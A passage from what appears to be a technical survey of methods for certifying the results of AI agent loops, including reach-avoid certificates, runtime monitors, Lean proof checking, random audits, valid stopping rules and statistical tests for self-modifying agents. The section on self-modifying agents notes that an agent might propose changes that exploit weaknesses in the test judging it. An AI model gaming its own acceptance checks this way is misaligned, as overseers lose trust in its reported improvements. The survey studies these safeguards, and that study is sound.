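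Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of acting on iCORE's records. In runs with a very small language model, the score for required work done correctly rose from 0.36 when the system only observed to 0.67 when it also sent problems back for repair. Even with repair, much of the required work was still wrong or unfinished. For open-ended tasks, where no validator captures everything people care about, they say the method can expose unsupported steps but can't certify the rest of an answer's quality.

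Adequacy is easiest to prove when the checker can try every case. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* describes a search for small programs that compute a Boolean function of eight inputs. The checker runs each candidate on all 256 input combinations, so it passes a program only if the program is correct. When it rejects a program, it returns an input on which that program failed. The search can then discard every candidate that fails on that input without losing a correct one.

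The search, which used no language model, needed an average of 10.4 calls to the checker with this feedback and 1,094 without it. Both versions found the same correct program every time. In the loops that revised code against visible tests, feedback added more wrong patches than correct ones, but here it could only save time because α was zero. When α is zero, r is 100% whatever the agent's success rate, and a weak agent only takes longer or runs out of attempts.

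Even a perfect checker can't lead a loop to a correct answer that its search can't produce. When the search could change only the lowest layer of operations in the program, it could produce 81 of the 2,187 target functions. For any of the others, a loop could halt only by running out of candidates.

### Certificates with states to reach and states to avoid

Most tasks have too many cases to check every one. But if you know how often the agent and the checker make mistakes, you can sometimes prove a bound on the probability of a bad ending. The ranking supermartingales used to prove termination treat all terminal states alike, whereas a reach-avoid certificate separates states to reach, such as "correct fix accepted", from states to avoid, such as "wrong fix accepted".

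Such a certificate can be a quantity V with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state to avoid.
- Until the loop enters either set, V is expected to fall by at least some fixed amount c > 0 at each step, whatever has happened so far.

The probability of ever entering a state to avoid is then at most V(start). This follows from Ville's inequality: if a quantity starts at 1, is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*). For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding $10.

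Dividing V by V(start) gives a quantity that starts at 1 and is at least 1/V(start) in any state to avoid. By the inequality, the probability of reaching such a state is at most V(start). Because V also falls by c on average, the loop enters one of the two sets with probability 1. It therefore reaches a correct state, without first entering a wrong one, with probability at least 1 − V(start).

In the bug-fixing loop without a cap, let V be 0 after a correct acceptance, 1 after a wrong one and v while the loop is running. An attempt leads to a wrong acceptance with probability 0.07 and to another attempt with probability 0.66, so the average next value is

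0.07 + 0.66v.

This is less than v if v is above 0.07/0.34, or 0.206. Choosing v = 0.21 proves that the loop ends correctly at least 79% of the time, which matches the figure from the Markov chain. The same choice gives a poor time bound of 0.21/0.0014 = 150 attempts, because V falls by only 0.0014 per attempt. A separate ranking supermartingale gives the true average of 2.94 attempts.

The termination proof needs only the 0.34 chance that an attempt produces a fix that passes. The reach-avoid proof also needs the chance that a wrong fix passes, which requires a definition of "wrong". It must also specify whether each other ending counts as bad. With a cap of three attempts, the tightest upper bound on the probability of a bad ending is 14.7% if running out of attempts is harmless and 43.4% if it counts as bad.

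The probabilities must hold after every history, as they must for a ranking supermartingale. For a bug the agent can't fix, the average next value is 0.1 + 0.9v, which is below v only if v is greater than 1, and a bound above 100% gives no information. The loop still halts on such a bug, and the termination certificate remains valid.

Some specifications require a result to become correct and stay correct. If an agent keeps working after it issues a refund, the shop needs exactly one refund to exist from some point on. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) study a broad class of such properties, including what must eventually happen, always hold or keep recurring. They prove that each property splits into termination problems, in which the system must enter some region of states, and safety problems, in which it must avoid certain regions or stay in the one it is in. A termination proof can show that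 the agent eventually issues the refund, but showing that nothing undoes or repeats it takes a safety proof, which is easier if the refund tool rejects a second request.

All these proofs concern a mathematical model, and the deployed system may behave differently. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that bets against the certificate while the system runs. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each step, stakes some of its money on V changing by more than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its total reaches $20. If the certificate is valid, these bets can't make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

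The monitor must be able to calculate V at each step. For a robot moving towards a target, V can be the remaining distance. In the bug-fixing loop, V depends on whether an accepted fix is correct, which nobody knows when the tests accept it. A monitor there could detect the tests rejecting more fixes than expected, but probably not accepting more wrong ones.

### What a proof checker certifies

Some loops can use a checker that almost never passes a wrong result. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and a list of axioms. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from those axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. (Lean also has a placeholder for missing steps and lets users add axioms, so a loop has to reject any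 proof that depends on the placeholder or on an unapproved axiom.)

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix in polynomially many operations. The new proofs show that the permanent requires more than polynomially many. Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)), up to a constant in the exponent. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

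A loop that searches for a proof of VP ≠ VNP and stops when Lean accepts one has halted correctly with respect to the formal statement. That statement must also match the intended one, which Lean can't check. For example, if the definition of a circuit accidentally left out multiplication, no circuit could compute even the 2 × 2 permanent. Lean would then accept a short proof of the formal statement that didn't establish VP ≠ VNP.

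A mistake in the statement can also stop the loop from succeeding. The lower bounds apply to every field (a kind of number system) except those of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. In those, addition and subtraction are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that omitted this exception would be false, so Lean would reject every attempted proof and the agent would keep trying until it reached its cap.

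Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

A proof can also pass formal verification before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Lean had checked only some of the 372 results in that release, so readers had to rely on the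 written arguments for the rest.

The same method works for software if someone can formally specify what the software must do. A proof that the shop's code always refunds the amount paid would rule out the three-line program that refunds nothing. It wouldn't rule out sending the money to a cancelled card unless the specification mentioned the card.

### Auditing a random sample

Many tasks have no formal specification, but a person can tell whether a finished result is right. Auditing a random sample of accepted results then bounds 1 − r, the share that are wrong, without requiring estimates of p, α or β.

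If a fraction e of accepted results is wrong, the probability that n random audits find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this probability 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. To show that at most 1% of accepted results are wrong, you need 299 audits with no errors, and for 0.1% you need about 3,000. If one audit finds an error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and a 1% limit takes about 475 audits.

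Bhardwaj and colleagues report a 1.8% bound for their repaired checkers. This is higher than 3/209, or 1.4%, because they used a more cautious two-sided interval. Their bound applies to α for one kind of damage, whereas an audit of accepted results bounds the error rate users experience.

Establishing a very low error rate takes many audits. In the 100-step task discussed earlier, the guarantee needed fewer than 0.05% of accepted results to be wrong at each step. Showing this would take about 6,000 audits per step, with no wrong results found.

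If the auditor notices only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. The sample must be random, because auditing the results that look suspicious or are easy to check gives no such bound. The team should also fix the sample size in advance, since someone who may stop whenever the figures look good will sometimes stop at a lucky moment. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem in their own log by reporting an interval that stays valid whenever people look. It describes the average false-accept probability over the recorded attempts, and they warn against treating it as a forecast.

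### Limiting wrong acceptances when the agent adapts

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, give a stopping rule that limits wrong acceptances however the agent adapts to the checker's feedback. It needs three inputs:

- a cheap checker that gives each proposal a score
- a set of past runs in which a slower, trusted check has labelled every proposal right or wrong
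- a target, such as a 10% limit on wrong acceptances

At each round, the rule tests whether the newest proposal's recent scores look like those of correct or wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. A statistical model assigns each proposal a number L, which estimates how many times likelier its scores would be if it were correct. Say that m past runs had a wrong proposal at this round. The rule calculates an e-value:

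E = (m + 1) × L(new) / (L(new) + the sum of L over the m wrong proposals).

If the new proposal is also wrong, it is one of m + 1 wrong proposals and on average accounts for 1/(m + 1) of the total, so E averages 1. A much larger E is evidence that the proposal is correct. With m = 99, L(new) = 30 and the other L values adding up to 20, E is 100 × 30/50 = 60.

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 is at least 500 with probability at most 1/500. If a run lasts up to 50 rounds and the loop accepts a proposal only when E is at least 500, the chance that it ever accepts a wrong one is at most 50 × 1/500, or 10%. This bound comes from adding the probabilities for each round, so it holds however strongly the rounds depend on one another, and the agent can use everything it learns.

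A threshold of 500 is often too strict. E can't exceed m + 1, so with 100 labelled runs, no single proposal could reach 500. (The full rule also lets several strong proposals pass together at a lower threshold.) Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to relax the threshold. They replay the rule on those runs at different settings and choose the most permissive setting that keeps errors within the target, even if the new run turns out as badly as possible. With 100 replayed runs and a 5% target, this allows about four wrong acceptances.

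By Theorem 5, the expected share of wrong results among those accepted is at most the target, whenever the loop stops, up to the point where it has the requested number of results. If the loop needs only one result, this expected share is the probability that a run ends with a wrong acceptance. Runs that accept nothing count as having no errors, so the theorem doesn't bound 1 − r. With a 10% target, if only one run in five accepts anything, up to half of the accepted results could be wrong. A team that cares about the results users receive also needs to know how often the loop accepts one.

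The main assumption is that the labelled runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. In practice, the model, the checker and the mix of tasks have to stay the same. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that many real applications don't meet this condition. After a model update, a team would need new labels.

The first test of the rule was a simulation in which a search moves around ten points on a circle, one of them correct. Over 50 rounds, the checker gradually shifts its extra reward from the correct point to a neighbour. With a 10% error target, the measured error was 8.2%.

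The second test was in protein design. A model proposed structures over 30 rounds, and fast software scored them and fed the best one into the next round. A design counted as correct if AlphaFold 3, a slower structure-prediction model, agreed with it to within chosen limits, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. Hegazy and colleagues labelled 300 runs, or about 9,000 proposals, for each of two design models. The error rose with the target but hardly changed when the loop had to return 5 or 10 designs instead of one.

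### Agents that modify themselves

An agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools between runs breaks the assumption that past and future runs are alike. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a statistical test for each change. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks with matching random seeds, and the test calculates a lower confidence limit for the average gain in reward. It then subtracts a penalty for how much the change shifts the distribution of rewards. The agent adopts the change only if the result is above a small negative tolerance.

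An ordinary 95% confidence limit would fail here, because an agent that checks its results after every task gets many chances to be misled by luck. An anytime-valid limit, usually derived from Ville's inequality, holds at all times simultaneously. The agent may also propose any number of changes, so the test divides a total allowed error probability among them. The kth change gets a share proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)). These shares have a finite sum even over infinitely many changes, so they can be scaled to keep the total within 5%.

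Each of these statistical tools has a published proof, but Sengupta calls it an open question whether combining them is safe for a self-modifying agent. The agent proposes its own changes and might find ones that exploit weaknesses in the test. A change also alters the tasks and data later used to judge the agent. The penalty is meant to account for this, but it requires a known limit on how strongly changes to the agent affect its environment. The correction for rewards that drift over time is only a heuristic in this setting.

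In single runs on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Sengupta's full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The live system ran without this test because the test took too long, so these gains aren't evidence that the test works either.

Even if the guarantee holds, it covers only how the new version compares with the old one, and the new version may still give wrong answers. Small losses could also accumulate. If the tolerance is 0.01, twenty accepted changes could in principle lower the average reward by 0.2. The test may also reject every change indefinitely, which Sengupta accepts as a consequence of caution.

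### Choosing a method

| Method | What it certifies | What it assumes | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of outside checks | A checker the agent can't edit passed each step that ran | The log is intact and its latest hash is stored safely | Work that outsiders need to inspect |
| Second required checker | The false-accept rate is no higher than before | Both checkers must pass the result | Tasks where rejecting good work is cheap |
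| Majority of repeated checks | The checker's usual verdict on one answer | Independent checks, and a usual verdict that is right | Noisy checkers without systematic errors |
| Adequate checker | Accepted results are correct | Passing implies meeting the specification | Tasks with few possible inputs or exact rules |
| Reach-avoid certificate | A minimum probability of ending correctly | Defined wrong states, and error rates that hold after every history | Systems with a reliable mathematical model |
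| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A sound kernel, and a statement that matches the intended one | Mathematics and critical software |
| Random audit | A maximum share of accepted results that are wrong | A random sample, an accurate auditor and a stable process | Large numbers of similar tasks |
| Valid stopping | A maximum expected share of wrong acceptances | Labelled past runs that resemble the new one | Repeated searches where the true test is expensive |
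| Anytime-valid test of changes | A new version scores about as well as the old one | The statistics survive the agent's own changes, which is unproven | Agents that modify themselves |
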